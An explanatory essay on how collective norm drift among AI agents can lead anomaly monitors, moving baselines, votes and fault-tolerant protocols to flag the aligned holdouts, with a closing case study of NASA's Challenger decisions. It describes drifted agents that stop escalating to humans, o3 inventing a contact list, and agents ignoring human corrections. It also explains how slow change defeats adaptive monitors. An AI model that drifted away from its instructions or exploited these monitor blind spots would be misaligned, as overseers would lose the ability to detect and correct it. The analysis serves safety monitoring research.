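# Collective norm drift that makes aligned AI agents look like the deviants

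## What does it mean for an aligned agent to become the apparent deviant?

Collective norm drift is a gradual shift in a group's standards away from what the people responsible for the group intended, without anyone deciding on the change. Some systems for catching misbehaving AI agents compare each agent with the rest of its group, so once most of the group has drifted, these systems could flag the agents that still follow the intended standards.

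Suppose a company runs twenty AI agents to triage security alerts. It instructs them to close the harmless alerts and pass anything doubtful to a human analyst. Most doubtful alerts turn out to be harmless. Over some weeks, eighteen of the agents start closing a few of the doubtful alerts themselves, then more, until they hardly escalate any. The other two carry on as before. A monitoring program compares each agent's escalation rate with everyone else's and flags these two as abnormal, although they are the only ones still doing what the company asked. An engineer adjusts them until they match the others and the program stops flagging them.

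The case is fictional, but the monitor is ordinary. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes "fleet-wide anomaly detection", a statistical search for agents that depart from established patterns. In one of its examples, a group of customer-support agents normally handles 84% of cases alone and escalates 13% to humans for technical reasons and 3% for billing. An agent that escalated far more cases would stand out, whatever its reasons.

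### Agents and their influence on each other

An agent of this kind is a language model (a program that takes in text and produces text) with software around it that lets it act. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes the agent as running in a loop. The model plans a step, the software carries it out with the available tools, and the model reads the outcome before planning the next step. For a triage agent, steps include querying a log, closing a ticket or paging an analyst. On each turn, the model can also read what other agents wrote or did, so its next step can depend on theirs.

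Agents can send each other messages, read and write a shared memory such as a file of working notes, and see one another's decisions. An agent that finds a long run of similar alerts marked "closed, no action" can infer how the team treats such alerts, even if nobody sent it a message.

A shared file can have a surprisingly strong influence on agents. Reid and colleagues recount an episode from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a group chat and files. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 model invented a contact list of 93 people. It asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to look the list up, and Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name. Every agent that later found the file treated it as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching, while humans repeatedly told them there was nothing to find. In this case the agents' beliefs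 drifted on a question of fact, but beliefs about how to do the job could spread through the same channels.

### Norms and intended values

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* describes norms as a group's rules about what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden for its members. Here, a norm is a standard that members of a group follow and expect one another to follow. The expectation matters as much as the behavior. Most people brush their teeth in the morning, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) points out, nobody does it because they expect others to. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri divides the expectations behind a norm into empirical ones, about what others do, and normative ones, about what others think people ought to do.

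Members' expectations of each other can differ from what they would do if left alone. In one survey that the encyclopedia cites, every landlord was willing to rent to an unmarried couple but guessed that only half of other landlords would be. The eighteen triage agents could be in a similar position, each inclined to escalate but going by what the others seem to do. There is some evidence of this kind of split in language models. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined the internal activity of models that had given in to a wrong majority and found the premise of the correct answer still represented there, though it notes that this does not show the models believe the premise.

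AI agents can be asked what they expect, though it is debatable whether they "expect" anything. Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026), in *Behavior is Not Enough*, had twelve agents play a repeated game in groups of four. Each agent received ten units per round and chose how many to put into a common pot, which was multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally. After every round, the researchers privately asked each agent what contribution was typical and what contribution was acceptable. In the fullest version of the set-up, the agents came to agree more closely on what was typical than on what was acceptable. Over twenty rounds, the spread of answers fell from 0.99 to 0.13 for typical contributions and from 1.04 to 0.37 for acceptable ones, on a scale of ten. Such questions are an imperfect gauge, however, because asking them and letting the agents see their earlier answers raised contributions in all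 four model families.

*In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) defines norms without reference to psychology. A regularity in a group is a norm if the members' reactions to one another keep it going and a similar group could have settled on something else. One of the paper's tests is to remove the agents' means of rewarding or penalising each other and see whether the regularity disappears. If the eighteen triage agents had each stopped escalating because the paging tool had become slow, with no influence between them, the regularity would persist and so fail the test. The monitor would flag the same two agents whether the cause was a norm or the slow tool, but repairing the tool would help only in the second case.

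An agent's intended values are the standards of behaviour that the people responsible for it meant it to have. In the triage case, the relevant standard is "when in doubt, escalate". An aligned agent keeps to its intended values, and a holdout is an agent or person that still keeps to them after most of the group has moved. Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment*, point out that safety researchers use "alignment" to mean agreement with human intentions and values, while researchers on groups of agents also use it to mean agreement among the agents' own objectives. The eighteen agents are very well aligned in that second sense.

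### Deviant from what?

A correction mechanism is anything that detects deviating agents and overrules, retrains, sanctions or removes them. It might be a vote that discards the minority answer, a monitor that alerts an engineer, or a system for agents to report each other. In the simplest reporting system that *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) tested, a single report from another agent triggers removal. All of these mechanisms need a reference point for measuring deviation.

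A fixed reference does not change when the group's behaviour changes. Examples are a written policy, a set of test alerts with known answers, and a record of how the agents behaved on the day the company approved them. A consensus reference comes from what the group currently does or says, such as the average escalation rate, the majority's answer, or a baseline that software recalculates each week from recent activity.

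The word "deviant" is therefore incomplete unless it is clear which standard the agent deviates from. The sociologist Howard Becker made this point about people, writing in a passage that appears in Open University course material that "social groups create deviance by making the rules whose infraction constitutes deviance". An extract from his *Outsiders* (1963) on the site of the publisher Simon & Schuster adds that scientists who take the label as given thereby accept the values of the group doing the judging. One can accept this and still think some standards are better than others. The two flagged agents deviate from their peers but comply with their instructions, and the monitor's output cannot settle which reference should count.

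A fixed standard can still be a poor one if it misses changes in the overall pattern of behaviour. No rule forbids closing any particular doubtful alert, so a checker that looks at one action at a time may find nothing wrong with the eighteen. *From Admission to Invariants* (Fernandez, 2026) describes a simulated agent whose use of low-risk tools fell from 72% of its actions to 26%. The rule checker recorded no violations, while a comparison with a snapshot of the agent's approved behaviour gave a rising score. The rule checker could not have recorded a violation in this example, because none of the six available tools was on the forbidden list.

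### The three links

For an aligned agent to end up as the apparent deviant, and to suffer for it, three things have to happen:

1. The group's norm moves away from the intended values.
2. The standard that the correction mechanism uses moves with the norm.
3. Correction lands on the holdouts.

Remove any one of these and the failure does not occur, though the company is left in a different position each time.

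If the norm never moves, typical behaviour is the same as intended behaviour, so comparing agents with their peers is a sensible and easy way to catch one that deviates. This is the normal case, and presumably the one the designers of such monitors have in mind.

If the norm moves but the company audits against a fixed reference that covers escalation, it correctly finds that eighteen agents are under-escalating and two are behaving properly. The company has a bigger problem than it thought, but it knows which agents to fix.

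Suppose instead that both the norm and the reference have moved, but an analyst reads the two agents' tickets before anyone changes the agents. The analyst sees that the escalated alerts really were doubtful and leaves both agents as they are. The other eighteen still close alerts they should not, but the disagreement stays visible to people.

That last point matters because disagreement often prompts a second look. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) models how a team that started with a correct majority can finish with an incorrect consensus when members hold back dissent, because the triggers for reconsidering disappear. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) describes a case in which three AI specialists all gave the same wrong answer about a patient. The audit's check for suppressed minority views did not flag the case,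 because there was no minority view to suppress. The triage group is in much the same state once the engineer has adjusted the two odd agents.

### Situations that look the same from the monitor

The most familiar case that looks the same is an agent that really has gone wrong. If the roles were reversed, with eighteen agents still escalating and two having stopped, the monitor would report the same split and raise the same flag, this time correctly. Correction was justified in the AI Village, for example, where the organisers eventually banned o3 for repeatedly spreading false information over months. Comparing agents with their peers cannot distinguish the two situations, so someone has to check what the company asked for.

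Capture by a committed minority differs from norm drift in that some members always advocate one position, whatever the others do. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) cites experiments in which a minority of agents scripted to do this overturned a convention among language-model agents. A group can also stay captured after the pressure ends. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues added stubborn agents to a population and later withdrew them, and on some topics the population kept its new opinion. Norm drift has no such minority, so an investigator looking for a culprit among the eighteen will find only small adjustments to what the others were doing. A holdout can resemble a committed agent because neither changes position, so stubbornness alone is a poor reason for suspicion. Capture and drift can also overlap, since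 a captured group may go on to "correct" its own holdouts, in which case capture has supplied the first link by another route.

Groups also change their norms for good reasons. Smoking in public without asking was once normal, and few people would call its decline a drift away from proper standards. In the triage case, the company might patch the flaw behind a whole class of alerts and agree that those alerts no longer need a human. Two agents that kept escalating them would be out of date, and it would be correct to adjust them. The test is whether the people responsible would endorse the new standard if they knew the facts. This can be hard to judge, because the group may have noticed something that those people have not.

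Freezing every standard would not solve the problem either. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) uses simulations to suggest that strong AI alignment may reduce people's own experimentation with new norms. *Control Charts for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes the dilemma in terms of monitoring. When agents legitimately learn from a changing environment, a monitor has to update its baseline, but if it does so from recent data, it can miss a change that is slow enough.

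### Does the failure have a name?

No published work up to December 2026 appears to name the whole sequence, though several come close. De Marzo and colleagues use "collective misalignment" for a population that settles on a position opposite to the one it would reach from an even start, which covers the group's movement. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI* lists "suppression of correct minority views by incorrect consensus" as a failure mode. In its example, a radiology agent spotted an abnormality on a scan, two other specialists called the scan normal, and the coordinating agent sided with the two even though it had noted that imaging expertise was relevant. This was a single bad decision that did not result from a shift in standards. Ye and Steinhardt found that in two of three simulated settings, their simplest reporting system removed well-behaved agents nearly as fast as bad ones because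 competitors filed false reports. The written norms did not change.

The closest existing concept is probably Reid and colleagues' "shared-understanding drift", in which a group's conventions and working assumptions move away from the truth or the task. They worry that the drifted group will resist correction from outside. In the triage case, correction meets no resistance but reaches the wrong agents.

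Two relevant concepts come from research on people. Diane Vaughan used "normalization of deviance" in a study of the *Challenger* disaster to describe how a group comes to accept departures from its own standard. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) applies the term to the human organisations that build AI, not to groups of agents. Carichon and colleagues warn that agents could fall into groupthink, Irving Janis's word for a cohesive group's tendency to put agreement ahead of realistic appraisal.

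This account of the failure combines research on human organisations, conformity among AI agents and monitoring. It starts from an aligned agent, but *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) reviews studies in which aligned agents form misaligned groups, and cautions that none of them establishes that the individual agents were perfectly aligned beforehand. The failure does not require perfect alignment, though, only an agent that keeps to the standard the others have dropped. A more serious weakness is that evidence for one part of the account is not evidence for the next. For example, a population's norms can drift while the monitor's standard stays fixed, and the reverse is also possible.

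## How does a correction mechanism come to target agents that have not changed?

The gap between an agent's behaviour and a monitor's standard can grow when either one changes. If the standard is the group's consensus, it shifts as the group's behaviour shifts, so an agent can become an anomaly without changing.

Four kinds of mechanism can come to target agents that have not changed: outlier detection, moving baselines, votes and ratings among the agents themselves, and fault-tolerant protocols that assume most agents are working correctly.

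### Why designers compare agents with each other

The company could avoid the problem by checking every agent against its instructions, but that requires knowing the right decision in each case. Nobody knows which doubtful alerts were dangerous until an analyst investigates them, and the company deployed the agents so that analysts would not have to investigate every alert. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026), a simulation study of how groups of agents degrade, notes that the correct answer is often unavailable for this kind of work.

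Known examples of bad agents are scarce too. Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *BlindGuard* that real attacks are rare and well disguised, and that a detector trained on one type of attack may not recognise another. They trained their detector only on normal behaviour and on artificial anomalies made by adding noise to that behaviour.

The right behaviour can also change. *Control Charts for Multi-agent Systems* describes a simulation in which five agents answered fifty questions, ten of which had answers that changed over time. Agents that stuck to their first answers fell to about 20% accuracy on the changing questions, no better than chance. Agents that kept learning did much better, but their behaviour never settled, and a monitor with limits fixed in an early period raised repeated false alarms. In *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies*, Amazon Web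 Services lists escalation rate among the behaviours worth tracking and warns that a baseline frozen at deployment "will eventually flag every day as anomalous".

### Outlier detection

An outlier detector measures how far each agent is from the rest. BlindGuard turns each agent's latest reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, adds information about the agent's neighbours and the whole group, and compares the result with every other agent's. The agents with the lowest average similarity get the highest anomaly scores, and the system blocks messages to and from them. The detector in *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) instead measures each agent's distance from a summary of the group's current conversation.

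Neither calculation depends on who is right. Suppose two agents have a similarity of 1 if they agree and 0.5 if they disagree. With eighteen agents on one side and two on the other, average similarity is 0.95 for the eighteen and 0.55 for the two, whichever side has gone wrong. These averages include each agent's similarity to itself, as BlindGuard's formula does.

In the triage example, suppose all twenty agents start by escalating doubtful alerts at a rate of 0.95. A share p of them, here two of the twenty (p = 0.1), keep to that rate, while the others' rate falls by d. Individual rates within each subgroup still vary a little, with a standard deviation of s = 0.05. The monitor calculates the mean and standard deviation of the whole group and flags any agent more than two standard deviations from the mean.

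The group's mean falls by (1 − p)d, so a typical holdout now stands that far above it. The group's variance (the square of its standard deviation) has two parts: s² from ordinary variation, and p(1 − p)d² from the gap between the subgroups. The holdout's score is therefore:

z = (1 − p)d / √(s² + p(1 − p)d²)

This gives 0.86 at d = 0.05, 2.0 at d = 0.15 and 2.6 at d = 0.30. The monitor starts to flag the holdouts while the others still escalate four doubtful alerts in five. A typical drifted agent never looks unusual, because even at d = 0.30 it is only 0.3 standard deviations below the mean.

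With a cutoff of 2, this monitor cannot flag typical holdouts if they make up a fifth or more of the group. As d grows, the holdouts get further from the mean, but they also increase the standard deviation, so their score can never exceed √((1 − p)/p). This limit is 3 for two holdouts in twenty and 2 for four in twenty.

A careful engineer might accidentally remove this protection by using medians, a standard choice for outlier detection because a few extreme values barely affect them. A median-based monitor takes each agent's distance from the group's median and divides it by the agents' typical distance from that median, rescaled to be comparable with a standard deviation. The majority determines both quantities, so the score has no ceiling for any minority. With eight holdouts in twenty, the mean-based score can never pass 1.2, but the median-based score passes 2 once the other twelve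 agents' rates have fallen by about 0.34, assuming that rates within each subgroup follow a bell curve.

A fixed reference reverses the result. If the monitor flags any agent whose rate is more than 0.10 away from 0.95, the two holdouts pass throughout, and the monitor flags the eighteen once their rates fall below 0.85. The table compares the three monitors for the original case of two holdouts. Its last row shows a point late in the drift, when the eighteen escalate almost nothing.

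| Fall in the others' rate (d) | Others' typical rate | Holdout's score, mean-based | Holdout's score, median-based | Typical drifted agent under the fixed reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.9 | passes |
| 0.15 | 0.80 | 2.0 | 2.5 | flagged |
| 0.30 | 0.65 | 2.6 | 5.1 | flagged |
| 0.90 | 0.05 | 2.9 | 15.6 | flagged |

Real detectors are much less reliable than this arithmetic implies. On *MAADBench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting anomalous agents, BlindGuard did no better than random guessing. Some unchanged agents may escape correction simply because the detector is bad at detecting anomalous agents of any kind.

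### Moving baselines

Many monitors store a baseline and update it gradually. AWS advises collecting two to four weeks of data, then using rolling windows, weekly for agents that the operator is still changing and monthly or longer for stable agents. A post on AWS's security blog calls for "living baselines that adapt as agents evolve".

In one simple version, the baseline b moves part of the way towards the group's current mean at each update:

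b(t+1) = b(t) + (1 − k)(mean(t) − b(t))

With k = 0.9, each update closes a tenth of the gap. If the mean falls by r = 0.005 per step, then at every step the gap shrinks to k times its size and grows by r, so it settles at r/(1 − k) = 0.05, where the two effects cancel. An alarm that requires a gap of 0.10 therefore never sounds, however far the mean falls.

A sudden fall does set off the alarm, but only briefly. If the mean dropped by 0.15 overnight, the gap would immediately exceed 0.10. After four updates it would shrink to 0.098, and the alarm would stop even if nobody had fixed anything.

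Suppose the monitor applies the same baseline and tolerance to individual agents. By step 30, the mean has fallen to 0.80 and the baseline to about 0.85. The two holdouts are still at 0.95, now just over 0.10 above the baseline, so the monitor flags them, but it passes a typical drifted agent, at about 0.78. The gap between the holdouts and the baseline keeps growing as long as the drift continues.

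*Control Charts for Multi-agent Systems* proves more generally that if a monitor sets its limits from the last w observations, a lasting shift can raise the alarm rate above the usual false-alarm rate only during the next w observations. After that, the window contains only data from after the shift. Adding up small deviations over time does not avoid this problem, because the monitor still measures each deviation from a moving reference. The paper conjectures that no monitor can both tolerate all legitimate learning and catch all slow harmful change. Its own charts track only the group as a whole, so they could miss the drift but could not single out an agent that had not changed.

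*When Agents Go Rogue* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that automatically corrects agents against a moving baseline. It compares an agent's activations, the numbers inside its language model as it produces a response, with a prototype of normal behaviour. The prototype starts as an average over runs known to be sound. When agents work in rounds, the system updates the prototype each round, giving 70% weight to the old prototype and 30% to the average of the agents it did not flag in the previous round. If an agent's activations diverge from the prototype by more than 0.12, the system pushes them back towards it, more strongly for larger divergences, and generates the response again.

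The system works well against the attacks it was built for. With up to 40% of agents compromised, it scored between 0.92 and 0.95 on F1, a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. In one setting, F1 fell from 0.95 to 0.87 without updates to the prototype.

The same system can also end up correcting unchanged agents in a group that nobody attacks, when most agents' behaviour shifts slowly. As long as each round's change is small, the system flags no one and the prototype follows the group. Eventually the unchanged agents differ from the prototype by more than 0.12, and the system flags them. The update uses only unflagged agents, so from then on the prototype follows the majority alone, and the correction step pushes the unchanged agents' activations towards the majority's. Excluding flagged agents from the average is meant to stop attackers from contaminating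 it, but here it speeds up the failure.

Xu and colleagues did not test this sequence, and a gradual change in what a group accepts may not show up in activations the way an attack does. They did find that performance declined once more than half of the agents were compromised, because the prototype became less reliable. A version for agents that work at their own pace kept the original prototype throughout and detected attacks almost as well, with F1 between 0.92 and 0.94, so a moving prototype is not always necessary.

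Slow change is also a security problem, because an attacker could exploit a monitor's tendency to adapt. There is little evidence on how well existing defences cope with it. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviewed 116 papers from 2021 to April 2026 and found no benchmark that tests threats that build up across sessions.

The result also depends on whose past behaviour goes into the baseline. Microsoft Sentinel, a security-monitoring product, sets the baseline for each user or other entity from that entity's own history, its peers and the whole organisation. For AI agents, Microsoft's Entra ID Protection detects departures from the agent's own usual activity, and AWS likewise recommends a separate baseline for each agent. A monitor that compares agents only with their own past should not flag the two holdouts, because they have not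 changed. If its baseline moves, it can still miss the slow change in the other eighteen. The company would then get no warning, but it would not correct the wrong agents.

Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes a detector that flags agents which abandon their declared role or depart from their instructions. The role and instructions are a fixed reference, but the detector compares sessions against them only after a statistical filter has picked out the unusual ones. If that filter learns what is usual from recent traffic, it may never pass on the eighteen agents' sessions for that comparison.

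### Votes and ratings

In a majority vote, the standard is whatever most agents chose in that case. Such a standard can hide drift for a while and then amplify it.

Suppose all twenty triage agents vote on each doubtful alert, and the group escalates only if more than half vote to. If the eighteen vote to escalate 65% of the time and the two holdouts 95%, independently of each other, the group escalates about 93% of doubtful alerts, almost the intended rate. The company sees little wrong, although most of its agents have drifted a long way. If the eighteen fall to 35%, the group escalates only about 13%. The holdouts then lose most votes, and their record makes them look like the least reliable members. Agents that run on the same model would tend to make the same mistakes on the same alerts, so the group's escalation rate would fall less abruptly in practice. The calculation also leaves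 out discussion before the vote, in which agents with the wrong answer can mislead the others.

A reputation system can turn such a record into a lasting penalty. *DART* (2026) describes one that permanently bars an agent from new tasks when its recent anomaly rate reaches 0.65. In a simulation with nineteen honest agents and three malicious ones, it isolated all three malicious agents and none of the honest ones. DART checks each output independently, so being outnumbered should not lower an agent's reputation. A system that relied on other agents' ratings would lack this safeguard, because the eighteen would rate the two by the standard that the eighteen now follow.

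### Fault-tolerant protocols and the honest majority

Computer scientists have long studied how a group can reach the right answer when some of its members are faulty. They call a member "Byzantine" if it may do anything, including sending different messages to different members. Protocols for this problem often have mathematical guarantees that hold only up to a certain number of faulty members.

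Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, adapted this approach to language-model agents. In each round, an agent:

1. sends its answer to its neighbours;
2. scores each neighbour's answer from 0 to 1, using its own language model as the judge;
3. discards up to F of the answers that scored below its own, starting with the lowest;
4. revises its answer in light of the rest.

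F is the largest number of faulty neighbours that the designers expect a sound agent to have. The researchers tested this method on groups of seven agents, with four strong, two weak and one adversarial. On mathematics problems, the agents' average accuracy ended at 53–55%, compared with 35–44% under an earlier method that trusted each agent's own stated confidence.

The guarantees also require enough connections between agents. For any two non-overlapping sets of agents, at least one agent in them must have F + 1 or more neighbours outside its own set. If twenty agents are split into two sets of ten, each agent has at most ten neighbours outside its set, even if every agent talks to every other. F therefore cannot exceed nine, so the guarantees cannot cover eighteen drifted agents out of twenty.

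Lee and colleagues define faulty agents by whether their answers are correct, so the faulty agents here are the eighteen that drifted. However, no agent can look up which of the others are faulty. If a drifted agent has come to treat escalation as a mistake, it will give the holdouts' answers the lowest scores and discard them first. The protocol will then run normally and help the group agree on the wrong standard.

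This might not happen if drift changes what agents do more than how they judge. A drifted agent may still rate "escalate" highly when it has to score an answer on its merits. Lee and colleagues' experiments cannot settle this, because they used questions with a definite correct answer and did not involve norms.

The underlying condition is that more than half of the participants are sound, which engineers call an honest-majority assumption. It is explicit in protocols of this kind and implicit in the rest. A median or a vote follows whichever side has more than half of the agents. The assumption is fairly safe if agents fail independently, or if an attacker has to compromise them one at a time, but much less safe when agents influence each other, because the same influence can move most of them together. "Honest" is also misleading here, because the eighteen may follow the protocol faithfully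 and report exactly what they think. Lee and colleagues would count them as both honest and faulty.

### A precedent from federated learning

Machine-learning researchers have seen correction mechanisms reject sound participants. In federated learning, many participants, such as phones or hospitals, train a shared model without pooling their data. Each participant computes an update, which is a long list of proposed changes to the model, and a central server combines the updates. If the server simply averages them, a single corrupted participant can distort the result.

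Researchers therefore devised combination rules that limit the influence of outliers. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2020) analyses three well-known ones. Krum picks the update with the smallest total squared distance to its nearest neighbours. The coordinate-wise median takes the median of each number in the updates separately. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. The paper shows that attackers can defeat all three when honest participants have different kinds of data.

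The rules can fail without any attacker. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) describes such rules as "middle-seeking" and shows that they discard unusual but honest updates too readily. In one experiment, honest participants trained a model to recognise handwritten digits, some of which were much more common in the data than others. The existing rules learned the two most common digits and ignored the other eight, because the updates that carried information about rare digits looked like outliers.

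The problem has persisted. *Federated Learning for Generalization, Robustness, Fairness* (2023), a survey, says that distance-based rules basically rely on participants having similar data. *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* (2025) makes much the same point about robust combination rules. *FUSE* (2026) covers federated learning that deliberately gives more weight to participants for whom the shared model works badly. These participants legitimately send larger updates, which the server cannot tell from an attacker's by size alone. FUSE still rejects up to 9.7% of these honest updates. It also assumes that fewer than half of the participants are corrupted, and gives the server a small set of trusted, labelled data as a fixed reference.

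This precedent is good evidence that a rule against corrupted members can target sound ones who differ from the rest. It is weaker evidence about drift, because the majority in the digits experiment was also sound and the participants merely had different data, whereas in the triage case the majority itself has drifted.

### How correction erases the old standard

After an engineer retrains the two triage agents to match the others, the group looks healthier because its agents agree more closely, but its mean escalation rate is further from the intended rate. For example, if the other eighteen agents' rates have fallen by 0.30, retraining the two lowers the group's mean from 0.68 to 0.65 and its standard deviation from 0.10 to 0.05.

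The correction also changes which agents count as outliers. An agent with a rate of 0.76 was 0.8 standard deviations above the mean before the correction and is 2.2 above it afterward. A monitor with a cutoff of 2 now flags that agent, even though it has already drifted most of the way. The monitor would also flag a low outlier, such as an agent at 0.54, so this effect does not push the group further down by itself. But it keeps the group closer to whatever rate it has drifted to, and it removes the agents most likely to pull the group back.

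Some measures of a group's health would record this as an improvement. Rath's proposed "Agent Stability Index" combines twelve measures. One, which makes up only about a twelfth of the index, is the share of decisions that reach unanimous or near-unanimous agreement. Another is how often humans have to override or correct the agents, which Rath calls "the ultimate drift indicator". A triage group that no longer brings doubtful alerts to a human would probably do well on that too, because people would see fewer of its decisions.

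The damage a correction does depends on its form. Rath proposes resetting a drifting agent by clearing its accumulated context and restarting it from its original prompts. This could help one of the eighteen drifted agents. A holdout would also get its original instructions back, but it would lose its memory of doubtful alerts that turned out to be dangerous, and it might start by reading the group's shared notes. Rath's results come from simulated workflows, so it is unclear how real agents would respond. Removing a holdout leaves no agent in the group that follows the old standard. Training new models on the group's consensus outputs would do more damage, because the new agents would learn the drifted standard from the start.

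Correction can also happen too fast for anyone to look into the disagreement. AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* recommends automatically isolating an anomalous agent within minutes by revoking its credentials. AWS's monitoring guidance instead sends ordinary behavioural anomalies to a human, which gives the holdouts a chance of avoiding correction if the reviewer reads their tickets. The containment procedure also saves a snapshot of the agent's memory and unfinished work before isolating it, so an investigator could still learn what the holdout was doing and why. AWS advises requiring more than one person to approve an isolated agent's return. This guards against restoring a compromised agent too early, but it makes a mistaken flag slower to undo.

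## How did NASA's standards shift before Challenger and Columbia?

NASA lost the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986 and *Columbia* in February 2003, each with seven people aboard. In both cases, the kind of damage that destroyed the shuttle had appeared on earlier flights, and NASA had come to accept it. Investigators reconstructed both histories almost decision by decision, showing how NASA moved away from its own standard while its safety reviews continued as usual.

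### The O-ring decisions

The shuttle launched with two solid rocket boosters, each assembled from steel segments. Two rubber O-rings, one of them a backup, sealed each joint between segments (a "field joint"). Putty shielded the rings from the burning fuel. Morton Thiokol made the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center managed the contract. According to the June 1986 report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, neither organization expected hot gas to touch the rings, let alone burn them.

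In a 1977 test, before any shuttle had flown, the joint opened slightly under pressure, although Thiokol had calculated that it would close. Leon Ray, a Marshall engineer, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". He also drafted memos in 1978 and 1979 for his branch chief to sign. The first warned of catastrophic failure, and the Commission found no reply to either. Thiokol did not believe that the opening would cause serious trouble, and the design stayed the same.

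In 1980, NASA classified the joint as having a working backup, while acknowledging in the same document that the second ring might not seal once the pressure had built up. After more tests, Marshall accepted in December 1982 that the backup was unreliable. The joint therefore broke a programme rule that such systems must survive a single failure. NASA waived the rule in March 1983, a week before the next launch. Several managers later testified that they had still expected the backup to work in nearly all cases.

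By then the rings had already begun to burn. The table lists the main episodes before *Challenger*'s last flight.

| Flight | Joint temperature | Damage | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | 70°F | First erosion in flight: 0.053 inches on a field-joint ring | Left out of the top-level review before the next flight |
| February 1984 | 57°F | Erosion in a field joint and a nozzle joint | Accepted, because calculations put the maximum erosion within what a ring could tolerate |
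| January 1985 | 53°F | Hot gas past the first ring in two field joints; heat reached a backup ring for the first time | "Not desirable but is acceptable" |
| April 1985 | 75°F | A nozzle ring lost 0.171 inches and never sealed; its backup lost 0.032 inches | Formal constraint on launches, then a waiver for every later flight |
| October 1985 | 75°F | Nozzle erosion; hot gas past the first ring in two field joints | Left out of the top-level review before the next flight |

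After the February 1984 flight, engineers began to allow for some erosion of the rings, which until then had meant that the joint was not working as designed. Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and a ring had sealed in the laboratory with 0.095 inches missing. NASA approved the next flight based on that margin of about 5%.

The January 1985 launch was the coldest so far, and Thiokol named low temperature as a factor for the first time. Its analysis was 18 pages long at an intermediate review but only one page long when it reached NASA headquarters, and that page did not mention temperature.

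The damage in April 1985 was nearly twice the supposed maximum. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, said the calculation applied only to rings that sealed, and this one never had. He said the leak test before launch had missed the fault because putty could hold the test pressure and hide a bad ring. The remedy was to test at 200 pounds per square inch instead of 100. But higher test pressure blew more holes in the putty, through which jets of hot gas could reach the rings. When Marshall and Thiokol raised the pressure for the nozzle joints from 50 to 100, the share of flights with nozzle-ring damage rose from 12% to 56%. At 200 it rose to 88%. Witnesses from both organisations told the Commission that they had known about this effect. They accepted more damage in exchange for a test that could find a faulty ring.

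Mulloy imposed the constraint on launches in July 1985 and then waived it flight by flight. He testified that it required him to check whether the latest damage lay within "our experience base". Damage on one flight therefore widened the range that engineers used to judge the next, much like the moving baseline of an automated monitor. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, compared this reasoning to Russian roulette, because NASA took each safe landing as a reason to lower the standard a little further. Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme, testified that his office received no anomaly reports about erosion because the booster project did not classify it as an anomaly.

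Some engineers never accepted this. In July 1985, Roger Boisjoly of Thiokol warned his vice president that the damage seen in April could kill a crew if it happened in a field joint. Thiokol set up a task force in August, but in October Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol manager, opened a report on its progress with "HELP!" and complained of constant delays. By then, Thiokol and Marshall had told headquarters that it was safe to keep flying.

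### The teleconference of 27 January 1986

The forecast for the next morning's launch was about 26°F (−3°C). That evening, Thiokol's staff in Utah joined a conference call with NASA managers at Marshall and the Kennedy Space Center. Boisjoly explained that cold made the rubber harder and slower to seal. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching with the rings below 53°F (12°C).

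NASA's managers objected to Thiokol's recommendation. George Hardy of Marshall said he was "appalled" by it but would not launch against the company's advice. He later said he had been appalled by Thiokol's reading of the data. According to the Commission, Mulloy argued that NASA had no minimum temperature for the joints and had flown 24 times without one. He said that if Thiokol invented a limit on the eve of a launch, the shuttle might not fly until April.

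Thiokol asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept arguing against the launch until they realised they were making no progress. By Boisjoly's account, no engineer in the room spoke in favour of it. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then made the decision, and one of them, Joe Kilminster, went back on the line to recommend launching. When a Marshall manager asked whether anyone disagreed, nobody answered.

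Lund later tried to explain why he had changed his mind. Thiokol normally had to show NASA that the boosters were ready, but that night, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." He realised only several days later that the roles had switched. With the burden of proof reversed, uncertainty counted in favour of launching, and the engineers had no way to prove that the boosters weren't ready. Feynman pointed out to Boisjoly that even on *Challenger*, five of the joints did not fail.

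Accounts differ on how hard NASA pushed Thiokol. Mulloy denied telling the company to reconsider, and Hardy thought the discussion resembled many earlier ones. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their position at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer.

The engineers resisted a further departure from the original standard, but they had already tolerated several. Their limit of 53°F was the temperature of the coldest previous flight, and Boisjoly testified that he had been comfortable flying within the range of existing data.

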